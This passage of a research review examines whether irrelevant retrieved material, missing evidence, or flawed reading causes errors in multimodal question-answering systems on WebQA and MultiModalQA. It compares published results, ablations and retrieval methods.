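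Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's most common mistake on complex questions was putting too many irrelevant facts in the tree, but they show only one case and give no count. Extra material did mislead the model here, even though the material was already a short list of facts written for the question. In the same study, ten volunteers each checked 50 WebQA questions and, on average, accepted 88.6 percent of the question splits and 85.8 percent of the reasoning paths.

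### Gains on questions that need several kinds of source

The method took first place on WebQA's public leaderboard in April 2024. The previous best system in Zhang and colleagues' comparison was PERQA, which filters sources in two rounds (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Progressive Evidence Refinement for Open-Domain Multimodal Retrieval Question Answering*). The table compares both systems with Solar, which converts everything to text. For MultiModalQA, "one kind" means questions that need only text, only a table or only pictures.

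| | Solar | PERQA | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA, source F1 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| WebQA, keyword accuracy | 59 | 64 | 73 |
| WebQA, combined score | 41 | 44 | 54 |
| MultiModalQA, one kind, exact match | 69.7 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| MultiModalQA, several kinds, exact match | 55.5 | 54.7 | 64.7 |
| MultiModalQA, several kinds, F1 | 65.4 | 60.3 | 65.7 |

On MultiModalQA, nearly all of the improvement in exact match comes from questions that need several kinds of source. The same pattern appears when Zhang and colleagues remove one part of the system at a time. The figures are exact match scores, with the change from the full system in brackets.

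| Part removed | One kind | Several kinds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Splitting the question | 68.6 (−1.2) | 55.2 (−9.5) | 64.8 |
| Narrow questions to the vision model | 68.3 (−1.5) | 56.2 (−8.5) | 65.2 |
| Entailment tree | 67.5 (−2.3) | 58.2 (−6.5) | 65.3 |
| Selection of facts by the small model | 67.2 (−2.6) | 58.4 (−6.3) | 65.2 |
| Feedback to GPT-3.5 | 67.8 (−2.0) | 59.2 (−5.5) | 66.1 |
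| Mixture of experts | 69.8 (0.0) | 63.4 (−1.3) | 67.3 |

Splitting the question mattered slightly more than the narrow questions about pictures, which Zhang and colleagues describe as particularly important. The overall scores in the last column are unreliable. Each should be a weighted average of the other two columns, with the same weights in every row, since the questions do not change. But the printed figures imply that questions needing one kind of source make up 61 percent of the set in one row and 80 percent in another.

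### What the comparison leaves open

Zhang and colleagues did not compare the same reader's accuracy with and without the unused rows and captions. Their closest test removes the entailment tree, so GPT-3.5 receives all the retrieved evidence along with the sub-questions. The score on questions needing several kinds of source fell by 6.5 points. But the same change also discards the reasoning steps and has GPT-3.5 write the answer instead of the trained T5 model. GPT-3.5 had not been trained on the benchmark's style of answer, which could lower its exact-match score.

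The scores on simpler questions do not fit the argument well. MultiModalQA supplies a whole table and ten paragraphs even when the question needs one cell. If surplus text were enough to mislead a model, cutting it should have helped on these questions too, but the gain over Solar was only 0.1 points. A defender of the view could reply that models err mainly when they have to take a name from one source and look it up in the next, because they can confuse it with a similar name in a distractor. That is plausible, but splitting the question would help with this step even if there were no distractors.

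The method takes its retrieval procedure from Solar, and the two have the same source F1 on WebQA, a point below PERQA's. So its 14-point gain in keyword accuracy over Solar comes from what happens after retrieval. The gain could come from removing unneeded details within the chosen sources, or equally from using GPT-3.5 and LLaVA-1.5, which Solar did not have.

The gain on MultiModalQA also looks larger in exact match than in F1, which is more lenient about wording. On questions that need several kinds of source, the lead over Solar is 9.2 points in exact match and 0.3 in F1. *MMAPG* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect of wording may be. Its system, which was not trained on the benchmark, has almost the same overall F1 as that of Zhang and colleagues (70.6 against 70.9) but a lower exact match (59.1 against 68.2). Hu, Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to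 answers that do not follow the benchmark's phrasing.

Another difficulty is that a system of the kind Zhang and colleagues object to has outscored theirs. The 2023 system UniMMQA turns tables and pictures into text for a T5 model. *Rethinking Information Synthesis in Multimodal Question Answering* (Rajput, Anvekar and colleagues, 2025) gives UniMMQA's MultiModalQA score as 67.9 with the smallest T5 listed, 71.3 with a larger one and 75.5 with a three-billion-parameter one. Enlarging the T5 model added 7.6 points without the tree or the fact base.

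Adding text helped three of the four models in one of Rajput and colleagues' own baseline tests. The models reasoned step by step over MultiModalQA questions, first without and then with detailed captions of the pictures and tables. With captions, accuracy rose from 64.6 to 70.4 percent for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024, and from 33.8 to 61.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model. A three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL also gained, while Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B lost 1.5 points. These gains are evidence against the view that general descriptions mislead models. However, a stronger Gemini model wrote the captions, so the weaker models may have benefited from its reading of the pictures and tables.

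They also ran the kind of test that Zhang and colleagues did not, by appending unrelated text to the input. Every method lost accuracy:

| Method, with Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Original | With unrelated text | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8 | 29.5 | 4.3 |
| The same, with captions | 61.5 | 55.4 | 6.2 |
| Search over several lines of reasoning | 57.1 | 52.5 | 4.7 |
| Their own system, which extracts facts first | 67.6 | 63.7 | 3.8 |

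This supports part of the view, since unrelated text does cause some wrong answers, and the system that extracts relevant facts from each source before combining them lost the fewest points. But that system still lost 3.8 points, only half a point less than plain step-by-step reasoning. The losses are also much smaller than the differences between the methods, whose scores span more than 30 points.

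### Asking a narrower question about a picture

Removing the question split and removing the narrow questions about pictures caused the two largest losses in Zhang and colleagues' ablations. Hu, Hua and colleagues (2022) had already fitted captions to questions in *PromptCap*, a captioning model that reads the question before it describes the picture. In one example, the question is what kind of food the restaurant on a sign serves. A general caption describes a traffic light on a city street, whereas PromptCap's caption mentions the McDonald's sign.

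PromptCap was trained on captions written by GPT-3, because no dataset existed of captions meant to help answer a particular question. GPT-3 received 20 human-written examples, a picture's general captions, and a question about the picture with its answer, and wrote five captions to help answer it. Each caption was then tested by having GPT-3 answer the question from it, and the best was kept. GPT-3 answered more accurately with PromptCap's captions than with those of the general captioning model from which PromptCap was trained. Accuracy was 3.8 points higher on OK-VQA and 5.3 points higher on A-OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge as well as a picture, and 9.2 points higher on VQAv2, where the picture usually suffices.

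This comparison is cleaner evidence than Zhang and colleagues offer, because little changes apart from the captions, but it concerns a different fault. The general captions were single sentences with little to cut, and they failed because they left out the detail that mattered. PromptCap may also drop unneeded objects, because its training captions appear to be shorter and cover fewer things, but no test separates this from the effect of adding the missing detail.

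The benefit was small on WebQA. With only the gold pictures as input, keyword accuracy was 57.2 with PromptCap and 55.4 with general captions. Zhang and colleagues scored 77.2 in the same setting. They attribute the gap to PromptCap's captions being too coarse and to multi-hop questions, which contain parts that no single picture can answer and so confuse a captioning model given the whole question. Splitting the question first avoids this confusion.

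That test had no distractors, so they can't account for the 20 points. Unneeded detail in the captions is also an unlikely cause, because the captions were short. A more natural explanation combines better access to the picture, a stronger language model, and the difference in training: Zhang and colleagues trained on WebQA, while GPT-3 saw eight solved examples.

Narrow questions can only help with pictures the retriever has found. Zhang and colleagues search general captions to find pictures, and Hu, Wang and colleagues object that this step may lose the detail that identifies the right one. MMAPG stores images separately and searches them directly when the question describes what a picture looks like.

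### Dropping whole items

Most systems use a simpler method than an entailment tree, discarding whole passages and pictures and leaving the rest unchanged. PERQA does this in two rounds. It first compares a vector for the question with a vector for each source and keeps the 16 nearest sources. Another model then scores each remaining source together with the question and the sources already chosen, adds the best one, and repeats until a stop signal scores highest. This helps with bridge questions, because the sources already chosen can supply the missing name. The reader then receives the original pictures instead of captions.

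Yang and colleagues also want to remove as much irrelevant material as possible, but unlike Zhang and colleagues, they consider leaving out a needed source worse than keeping an irrelevant one. They argue that a reader can learn to cope with distractors but cannot answer without the key source, so their filter accepts more doubtful sources. On questions that need several kinds of source, 81.7 percent of the sources it chose were gold, compared with 86.1 percent for SKURG, an earlier system. However, it found 80.7 percent of the gold evidence, compared with SKURG's 75.7 percent, and exact match was 2.2 points higher.

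The PERQA ablations can be used to roughly separate the two errors, though they were not designed for it. The table shows three weakened versions of PERQA, all with the same reader, on MultiModalQA questions that need one kind of source.

| Version of the filter | Chosen sources that are gold (%) | Gold sources found (%) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | 62.7 | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| First round only, with simpler training | 42.4 | 68.0 | 58.4 |
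| Random first round, normal second round | 61.2 | 53.0 | 54.9 |

From the top row to the second, the reader receives far more distractors and almost the same gold evidence, and its score drops by 3.2 points. From the top row to the bottom, the share of distractors hardly changes, but gold evidence falls by 16.7 points and the reader's score drops by 6.7. Distractors have a similar effect on questions that need several kinds of source. There, the gold share of the chosen sources falls from 62.8 to 43.3 percent, the evidence found stays within half a point, and exact match drops by 3.1 points. These are estimates, because different versions fail on different questions, but they suggest that distractors lower scores less than missing evidence does.

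*Faithful in Steps* (Liu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that received everything the search returned with one that received only what a published filter kept. On questions that need one source, filtering improved both the answers and the citations (the sources the model names in support). On multi-hop questions, the citations still improved, but the answers got worse.

The QDRAG paper explains this with a question about the hair colour of the actress who voices the girl mammoth in *Ice Age: Continental Drift*. A passage about the film matches the question, but a photograph of the actress, Keke Palmer, does not, because the question never names her. A filter that scores each item against the original question therefore discards the photograph, which shows the answer. QDRAG instead splits the question first and scores every item against each sub-question. One version, QDRAG-C, splits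 the question using the first search results, then filters those results. The other, QDRAG-R, splits the question without them and runs a new search for each sub-question.

Cutting evidence alone left the answers about as good as before, while the version that clearly improved them brought in new evidence. These results come from tests with a seven-billion-parameter reader and a weak retriever, where the score is the share of the correct keywords that appear in the answer. The unfiltered system scored 42.4 on MultiModalQA and 57.8 on WebQA. QDRAG-C, which only cuts, scored 43.3 and 56.7. QDRAG-R, which has another chance to find what the first search missed, scored 49.2 and 61.7. Liu and colleagues trained QDRAG-R with a reward for how much of the gold evidence its sub-questions retrieve.

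Liu and colleagues also tested QDRAG-C with a stronger retriever:

| What the reader receives | MultiModalQA answers | MultiModalQA citations | WebQA answers | WebQA citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All retrieved items | 67.7 | 51.3 | 70.7 | 60.9 |
| Items kept by the published filter | 67.9 | 71.9 | 68.5 | 65.3 |
| Items kept by QDRAG-C | 70.7 | 74.7 | 70.7 | 75.1 |

Changing the retriever raised the unfiltered system's answer scores by 25 points on MultiModalQA and 13 on WebQA. Filtering with QDRAG-C then added three points on MultiModalQA and none on WebQA, but it raised citation scores by 23 and 14 points. This suggests that extra items mostly affect which source the model cites, and that the answer is often still right. In Liu and colleagues' own example, a model with unfiltered input is asked the colour of the designer Giorgio Armani's hair. It correctly answers "white", but when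 it names its source it gives most weight to a photograph of another white-haired person.

One of their tests does vary the number of distractors while keeping the task the same. They gave a model a statement about images and a list of images it could cite. As they added up to ten distractors to the list, the model's citations became less accurate and less complete. But part of this result follows from the design, because a model can hardly cite a wrong image when the list contains only right ones. The test also didn't evaluate the model's answers, only its citations.

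In *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker* (2024), as with QDRAG, finding evidence helped more than filtering it. A one-billion-parameter model answered 19.6 percent of MultiModalQA questions correctly without retrieval and 50.9 percent with images from a standard retriever. A trained reranker raised this to 54.8 percent.

### Training one model to filter and answer

The system with the highest published WebQA score makes cutting extra evidence part of the answering model's training. *MMRAG-RFT* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen2.5-VL 7B in two stages using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and training favours those that score well.

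In the first stage, the model classifies one source at a time as relevant or not. It gets one point for replying with just "Yes" or "No" and another for being right. The training examples pair the gold sources with the hard negative most similar to the question. This stage produces a shortlist. In the second stage, the model reads the shortlisted sources together, writes out its reasoning, names the relevant sources and gives the answer. It is rewarded for following the format, for the sources it names (scored as the average of precision and recall), and for how closely its answer matches the reference.

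Zhao and colleagues' system had a combined score of 58.3 on WebQA, compared with 54.1 for Zhang and colleagues' system. Keyword accuracy rose from 72.8 to 76.3 and source F1 from 88.6 to 89.1. The combined score is higher than the human score of 52.4, but only because of fluency, as people had much higher keyword accuracy. The third part of the reward is almost identical to the benchmark's fluency formula, so some of the improvement comes from training directly on the metric.

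Zhao and colleagues' ablations, which use a smaller three-billion-parameter model and less training data, show that the first filter contributes little to the answers. Removing the first stage lowered source F1 from 76.9 to 61.9 but the combined score only from 50.9 to 49.5, while removing the second stage lowered the combined score to 24.4. A poorly trained first filter was worse than none, since the combined score dropped to 45.4 when they replaced reinforcement learning in the first stage with ordinary training on labelled examples.

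The larger model's results were similar. Trained on only 5,000 selected questions, it had a source F1 of 78.6, ten points below Zhang and colleagues', but its combined score was close to theirs, at 53.8 against 54.1. A model can apparently choose sources much less accurately and answer nearly as well, perhaps because it ignores the wrong ones or can answer some questions without the sources.

### Where the best scores stand

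Zhao and colleagues report the best results on both benchmarks, but their exact match of 71.7 on MultiModalQA covers only questions about images. Among these systems, the highest score on all of MultiModalQA is 76.4, which Rajput and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o mini, about one point above UniMMQA. Another system, presented in *VLMT* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reached 47.6 on WebQA.

| System | WebQA, combined score | MultiModalQA, exact match on all questions |
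|---|---|---|
| PERQA, 2023 | 44.4 | 62.8 |
| UniMMQA, 2023 | – | 75.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 54.1 | 68.2 |
| VLMT, 2025 | 47.6 | – |
| Rajput and colleagues, 2025 | – | 76.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 58.3 | – |

These systems rely on models well behind the strongest now available, so their scores do not measure how well a model of late 2026 could answer the same questions. Newer work also uses altered versions of the benchmarks. *Failure is Feedback* (2026) uses a WebQA variant with 4,966 questions over 7,662 whole documents, and *Subtraction Gets You More* (2026) searches a WebQA collection of more than a million texts and images, so the results of these two papers cannot be added to the table.

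Errors in the benchmarks make the smaller score differences less meaningful. Rajput and colleagues found misspelled and outdated reference answers in MultiModalQA, including a film title printed as "laughin". Correcting them raised the score of their seven-billion-parameter system by 4.0 points and that of plain step-by-step reasoning by 1.2. Filtering adds about three or four points in most of these experiments, and correcting the labels in MultiModalQA can change a score by at least that much.

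## The view that missing or lost evidence does more harm

In several of the filtering experiments, improving the search raised scores more than removing text did. Researchers who consider missing evidence more harmful give the same explanation as Yang and colleagues, that a model can cope with distractors but not with the absence of a source it needs. The retriever may fail to find that source, or a caption may leave out a detail during conversion to text.

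*CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) supports this view because its results improved far more with better evidence than with a larger model. The benchmark has 1,863 questions over 4,987 Wikipedia articles and 4,431 pictures, and answering one takes 3.5 steps on average. Without any evidence, GPT-4o answered 24.3 percent of the questions exactly right and the smaller GPT-4o mini 19.8 percent. With all the articles and pictures needed to answer them, the models reached 66.1 and 58.8 percent. The evidence added about 40 points for either model, while using the larger model added 4.5 points without evidence and 7.3 with it. The gap between these gains might be smaller with a much stronger model.

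The same study also contains the best argument against this view. Three retrieval systems with GPT-4o as the reader scored between 14.2 and 19.2 percent on exact match, below GPT-4o with no evidence. Missing evidence cannot explain that drop, because GPT-4o alone had none of the evidence, so something in the retrieved material did harm. Cai and colleagues blame irrelevant items as well as gaps. The harm was smaller on F1, a more lenient measure. M²RAG, the system with the lowest exact match, had almost the same F1 as GPT-4o alone (27.5 against 27.6), so many of its answers probably mixed right facts with wrong or missing ones.

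### Finding every piece

A search for a multi-hop question succeeds only if it returns every piece of evidence. Suppose a retriever finds each piece with probability $p$, and finding one piece does not affect the chance of finding another. The probability of finding all $n$ pieces is then

$$P(\text{all } n) = p^n$$

A retriever that finds each piece of evidence independently with probability $p = 0.76$ finds both pieces needed for a two-hop question 58 percent of the time and all three needed for a three-hop question 44 percent of the time.

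In practice the pieces are not independent. If the retriever fails on the same questions for every piece, the chance of a full set stays at 76 percent. If each failure falls on a different question, it drops to 52 percent for two pieces and 28 percent for three. In general,

$$1 - n(1-p) \;\le\; P(\text{all } n) \;\le\; p$$

as long as the left side is not negative. The pieces also differ in difficulty, and the hardest one, such as the later piece in a bridge question, sets the ceiling. A retriever that finds the first piece 95 percent of the time and the second 40 percent of the time can never have a full set for more than 40 percent of questions.

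Park, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *DocHop-QA*, measured this gap on a benchmark of 11,379 questions about biomedical articles, with evidence in paragraphs and tables. Answering a question takes 4.6 hops on average. They tested three retrievers: one that matches words (BM25), one that compares vectors (GTR-large) and one that combines word statistics with a language model.

| Retriever | Gold pieces in top 5 | Full set in top 5 | Gold pieces in top 10 | Full set in top 10 |
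|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics with BERT | 68 | 32 | 77 | 41 |
| BM25 | 71 | 35 | 79 | 42 |
| GTR-large | 76 | 39 | 84 | 48 |

Even the best retriever missed part of the evidence for more than half of the questions when it returned ten items. If each piece were retrieved independently, questions averaging 4.6 pieces would have a full set in the top five only about 28 percent of the time, so the successes cluster on easier questions. The short list also makes a full set harder to retrieve, since a question with five gold snippets gets them all in a list of five only if the list contains no distractors.

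These figures may overstate how well the retrievers perform. For about three quarters of the questions, Park and colleagues chose the gold snippets by ranking passages by their similarity to the question, which is close to what a retriever does. Jonah and colleagues' baseline found the full set less often on bridge questions.

Park and colleagues also measured the effect on answers, using 50 questions and Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer. The model scored 10.2 with the question alone, 28.2 with five retrieved snippets and 48.5 with only the gold snippets. People who had the full documents scored 58.6. The 20-point gain from retrieved to gold snippets reflects both the addition of missing evidence and the removal of distractors. Part of the gain may also come from shared wording,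 since the reference answers draw on the gold snippets. Still, people scored highest even though they had the most surplus text.

Reporting only whether a retriever found something relevant can make it look much better than it is. M²RAG returned at least one gold item among its first five for 71.0 percent of the questions in CrossModalQA, but on average those five items contained only 32.2 percent of the gold evidence. On questions that require comparing a set of pictures, it returned at least one gold item 85.9 percent of the time but only 27.8 percent of the gold evidence on average, and it answered 4.8 percent of these questions exactly right.

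### Evidence already found can crowd out the rest

*Subtraction Gets You More* describes how a second search that uses what the first one found can fail to retrieve the missing evidence. In one example, the system already has evidence about a football competition, the Lancashire Senior Cup, and still needs the emblem of Bolton Wanderers. Many systems build the second query by adding the vector of the evidence found to the vector of the question. This moves the query closer to the Lancashire Senior Cup, so the search returns more items about the cup and the emblem drops out of the top results. The paper calls this semantic anchoring.

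Its method, GRAIL, subtracts the evidence instead:

1. Training first places text, table rows and images in one vector space, so that a picture of a thing lies near a text about it. Without this step, subtracting a picture would not remove the matching text.
2. GRAIL averages the vectors of the items already found, giving more weight to those closest to the question. The result is $h$.
3. It works out how much of the question's vector $q$ points in the direction of $h$, and removes a share $g$ of that part:

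$$q_{\text{gap}} = q - g\,\frac{q \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h$$

4. It searches with $q_{\text{gap}}$.

A small trained component sets $g$, between 0 and 1, for each question. The average $g$ is between 0.23 and 0.29, depending on question type, so GRAIL removes only about a quarter of the overlap.

An invented example with two dimensions shows the effect. Let the first dimension stand for the cup and the second for Bolton's emblem. The question is $q = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the evidence found is $h = (1, 0)$. Another item about the cup lies at $(1, 0)$, and the missing emblem lies at $(0, 1)$. With $g = 0.3$, the similarities (cosines) are:

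| Query | Vector | Similarity to another cup item | Similarity to the emblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Question plus evidence found | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Question minus part of the evidence | (0.56, 0.6) | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Only subtraction ranks the emblem above the repeat.

In the main experiment, the researchers held back one gold item for each MultiModalQA question, supplied the others, and searched a collection of 419,750 texts, table rows and images for the missing one. They also tested a language model that takes the evidence, including images, as input and writes a new search query in words.

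| Method | Missing item ranked first (%) | Missing item in top 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 16.2 | 48.5 |
| Adding the evidence found | 11.6 | 39.8 |
| New query written by a language model | 13.4 | 36.2 |
| Subtracting the evidence found (GRAIL) | 17.6 | 47.5 |
| Choosing to add or subtract for each question | 22.2 | 53.8 |

Adding the evidence was worse than ignoring it, which supports the account of anchoring. Subtracting it alone barely beat the plain question at the first rank and did slightly worse in the top 20. Most of the gain came from a classifier that chose between the two methods. Adding worked better when the missing piece concerned the same subject as the rest, and subtracting when the search had to move to another subject. On composed questions, where the answer to one part supplies a name for the next, subtracting ranked the missing piece first in 20.1 percent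 of cases, against 7.4 percent for adding.

In a more realistic test, GRAIL began with no gold evidence. It retrieved six items, then two, then two more, subtracting at each step. These ten items contained 46.5 percent of the gold evidence on average, compared with 44.7 percent for a single search that returned ten. GPT-4o mini's exact match score rose from 33.7 to 36.4. These gains are modest, but the gold items that GRAIL added had ranked around 32nd in the single search, so a plain search would have had to give the reader about three times as many items to include them.

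Subtraction can also remove too much. One question compares the urban area of Pontarlier with that of Lons-le-Saunier, another French town, which appears in a picture. After GRAIL subtracted the picture, table rows filled most of the top ten, including neighbours of the needed row. But the row for Lons-le-Saunier ranked only 91st, because the picture and the row concern the same town. On WebQA, where each question needs several items of the same kind, building the list step by step found at most 0.3 points more gold evidence than a single search.

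In these cases, a reader could interpret all ten items correctly and still be unable to answer, because repeats took the place of the emblem. Zhang and colleagues could fairly count this as harm from surplus material. Removing the repeats frees places in the list, but this helps only if the system then searches for something different.

### What a caption leaves out

Even when a retriever finds the right picture, the reader model may not receive the fact it needs. Chang and colleagues blamed GPT-3's poor results on WebQA's image questions on the "lossy textual representation of images". For each gold picture, GPT-3 received a Wikipedia description, a generated caption and a list of tags. This raised its keyword accuracy on colour questions from 30.8 to 42.5, but accuracy fell from 19.0 to 17.3 on shape questions and from 14.2 to 13.8 on number questions. People scored about 95 on all three.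 A general caption rarely gives the number of windows in a tower, so the gold evidence counted as present under the benchmark's labels even though the text lacked the needed fact.

This explanation is incomplete. VLP, the other model in that study, received numerical features from 100 regions of each picture instead of a caption, and the gold pictures did not help it on colour questions either. Some of the failure must therefore have occurred because the models of 2021 were poor at interpreting pictures in any form.

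*MuRAG* (2022) was an early attempt to avoid the conversion by giving the reader model the image itself. One encoder turns the question and every stored image-text pair into vectors, and the system picks the pairs whose vectors have the highest dot product with the question's. According to Bai and colleagues, it passed four sources to the reader model. General vision-language models such as GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro now accept images directly, so a system no longer needs a specially built reader.

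*Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that few studies had systematically compared the two kinds of retrieval in complete question-answering systems. Much of the evidence concerns the search step. *mRAG* (2025) tested searches in which the query is a picture, using captions written by a two-billion-parameter vision-language model. Adding a caption to the query picture raised the share of correct first results by one point. Adding captions to both the query and the stored items made the search much worse than using pictures alone, and using captions alone also did badly. According to *mRAG*, the likely cause is that similar pictures can get different captions. One caption of a building may mention its towers and another its red roof.

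Whether text or page images lead to better answers depends on the material. Park and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same scientific articles in several forms. It scored 28.8 with extracted text, 21.0 with page images and 32.1 with both. Luo and colleagues found that images did better than text for single long documents. Neither study replaced pictures with captions. Park and colleagues' results suggest that replacing text with images can lose information too, and that giving the model both forms recovered some of it, even though the two forms mostly repeated each other.

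Captions also provide evidence that surplus text does harm. *MM-BRIGHT* (2026) added machine-written captions to text queries and measured nDCG@10, a score for how high the relevant documents rank among the first ten. Retrievers that match on general meaning improved, but DiVeR, a retriever designed for questions that require reasoning, lost 12.0 to 12.4 points, whichever model wrote the captions. *MM-BRIGHT* suggests that DiVeR works best with short queries written by people. In this experiment the captions affected only retrieval. They pushed relevant documents down the list, so the surplus text was itself a cause of missing evidence.

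### Random documents that seemed to help

If missing evidence is the main cause of wrong answers, useless text should do little harm when the gold evidence is present. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, tested this on 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google, each with one gold passage from Wikipedia. They added either passages that a retriever had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer, or passages picked at random from 21 million. The table gives the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter Llama2 when the gold passage came last, next to the question.

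| Passages added | Look-alikes (%) | Random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |

Adding one look-alike passage lowered accuracy by nearly 14 points, even though the input also contained the answer. This drop is strong evidence for Zhang and colleagues' view. Adding random passages first lowered accuracy and then raised it slightly above the starting point. MPT, another small model, gained more, from 21.5 to 29.3 percent, while Falcon lost accuracy. The position of the gold passage also affected accuracy. With 14 random passages between the gold passage and the question, Llama2's accuracy was 35.3 percent.

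The gain also appeared with ordinary search results. Llama2 answered 18.7 percent of questions correctly with four retrieved passages, and 25.3 percent when 15 random passages were added. Reddit posts worked better still, and strings of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suspected that the model's attention settles too narrowly on a few words when the input is short. Adding random passages made the attention about three times as spread out, measured by entropy, but the researchers could not show that this caused the gain.

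Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and looked for their cause in the test conditions. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens (words or parts of words) and told the model to write "NO-RES" if no passage contained the answer. The software cut off every output after 15 tokens. Many of the outputs counted as errors were therefore answers cut off too early, or cases where the model wrote "NO-RES" despite having the gold passage. These failures often became less common as the researchers added random passages, which made the passages look useful.

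Llama3 was an extreme case. When given only the gold passage, it produced placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, in 73.6 percent of its outputs, and its accuracy was 14.6 percent. Mazuryk and colleagues then used each model's normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and removed both the length instruction and the "NO-RES" option. The table compares accuracy, in percent, under the two sets of conditions.

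| Model | Original: gold only | Original: with 14 random | Revised: gold only | Revised: with 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Under the revised conditions, random passages helped no model and lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a differently worded instruction, Qwen2.5 still gained about two points, so the benefit did not vanish. Such small losses from 14 useless passages are consistent with the view that missing evidence does more harm. But Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the look-alike experiment only under the original conditions, so the prompt and the output limit may also have contributed to the 14-point loss from a single look-alike.

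The experiments with ordinary search results count against missing evidence as the main cause of error, at least for an old, small reader. When the retriever returned ten passages, the answer appeared in them for 60.9 percent of questions, but Llama2 answered only 21.1 percent correctly. The reader therefore failed on at least 39.8 percent of questions even though the answer was in its input. Some of these matches are accidental, because a passage can contain the right name in an unrelated sentence, and the output limit must have caused some of the failures.

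### When gold images beat gold images plus gold text

Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4o different parts of the gold evidence for the five question types in CrossModalQA and scored its answers by exact match.

| Question type | No evidence | Gold articles | Gold images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify something by its look, then find a fact about it | 20.2 | 75.7 | 30.9 | 77.3 |
| Identify something by facts, then describe its look | 29.8 | 31.1 | 66.6 | 64.2 |
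| Go from look to facts and back to look | 37.2 | 39.4 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Find what several pictured things share | 21.7 | 81.1 | 43.5 | 82.9 |
| Compare a set of pictures | 8.3 | 17.0 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| All questions | 24.3 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 66.1 |

For the two question types whose answer lies in a single image, GPT-4o did better with the gold images alone than with all the gold evidence. Cai and colleagues call this an "oracle shortcut". The model was supposed to use the articles to identify what the question refers to, then look at the image of it. Supplying the gold image reveals what the question refers to, so the model can skip the steps that need the articles.

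The shortcut explains why the reader didn't need the articles, but not why adding them lowered the score, since the reader had the same pictures in both conditions. Distraction is a more natural explanation for the drop. Each gold article contains far more text than the one fact on the path to the answer, and all of it is redundant once the reader can get the answer from the picture. GPT-4o mini lost 5.2 and 7.0 points on the two types, while GPT-4o lost 2.4 and 4.6.

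These losses are small compared with the loss from leaving out an article that the question needs. Without the needed articles, GPT-4o's score fell by 46 points on questions that ask for a fact about something identified by its appearance, and by 39 points on questions about what several pictured things have in common.

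## The view that the fault lies in how the model reads

On two of the five question types in Cai and colleagues' test, GPT-4o did worse with gold images and gold articles together than with the images alone. Neither missing nor false evidence can explain that loss, and the third view blames the reader for it. A sound reader would give the same answer whether or not its input held material with no bearing on the question. If extra evidence $E$ adds nothing for a reader that already has the question $q$ and the gold evidence $G$, then

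$$P(a \mid q, G, E) = P(a \mid q, G)$$

for every possible answer $a$, and any difference between the two sides is a reading error.

On this view, improving how the model reads is a better remedy than filtering the evidence more strictly. A filter has to judge each item before the answer is known, and it may discard what the question needs, such as the photograph of Keke Palmer. Models also misread evidence when retrieval succeeds, as Llama2 often did in Cuconasu and colleagues' test. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that even capable small models struggle to base their answers on the passages they receive.

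The equation assumes that someone has already separated the irrelevant material from the rest. But the model has to do that itself, and training it to ignore text more readily may make it ignore useful text too.

### Attention heads and logits

A language model splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector for each one. Every layer updates these vectors, partly through attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads. For each token, a head gives weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the token's vector. The weights sum to 1, so the more weight a head gives to an irrelevant sentence, the less it can give to the question.

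The next word depends on the vector of the last token. The model converts it into a logit, a raw score, for every token $t$ that could come next, and then into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\ell_s}}$$

Lowering a token's logit $\ell_t$ by 1 divides its odds against every other token by about 2.7. An irrelevant sentence can therefore cause a wrong answer by raising the logit of a wrong token or lowering that of the right one.

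### Words in the context become likelier answers

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put unhelpful text before simple prompts such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". The text might give the colour of bananas or the capital of Canada, or it might be the single random word "Promotion". In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the word from the context became a more likely answer every time, even when it was random. Its probability usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001 and could rise tenfold to a hundredfold. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. Relevance cannot explain the effect, since it occurs even with random words, but content affects its size. False statements, such as one that bananas are green inside, raised the probability of the wrong word more than true ones did.

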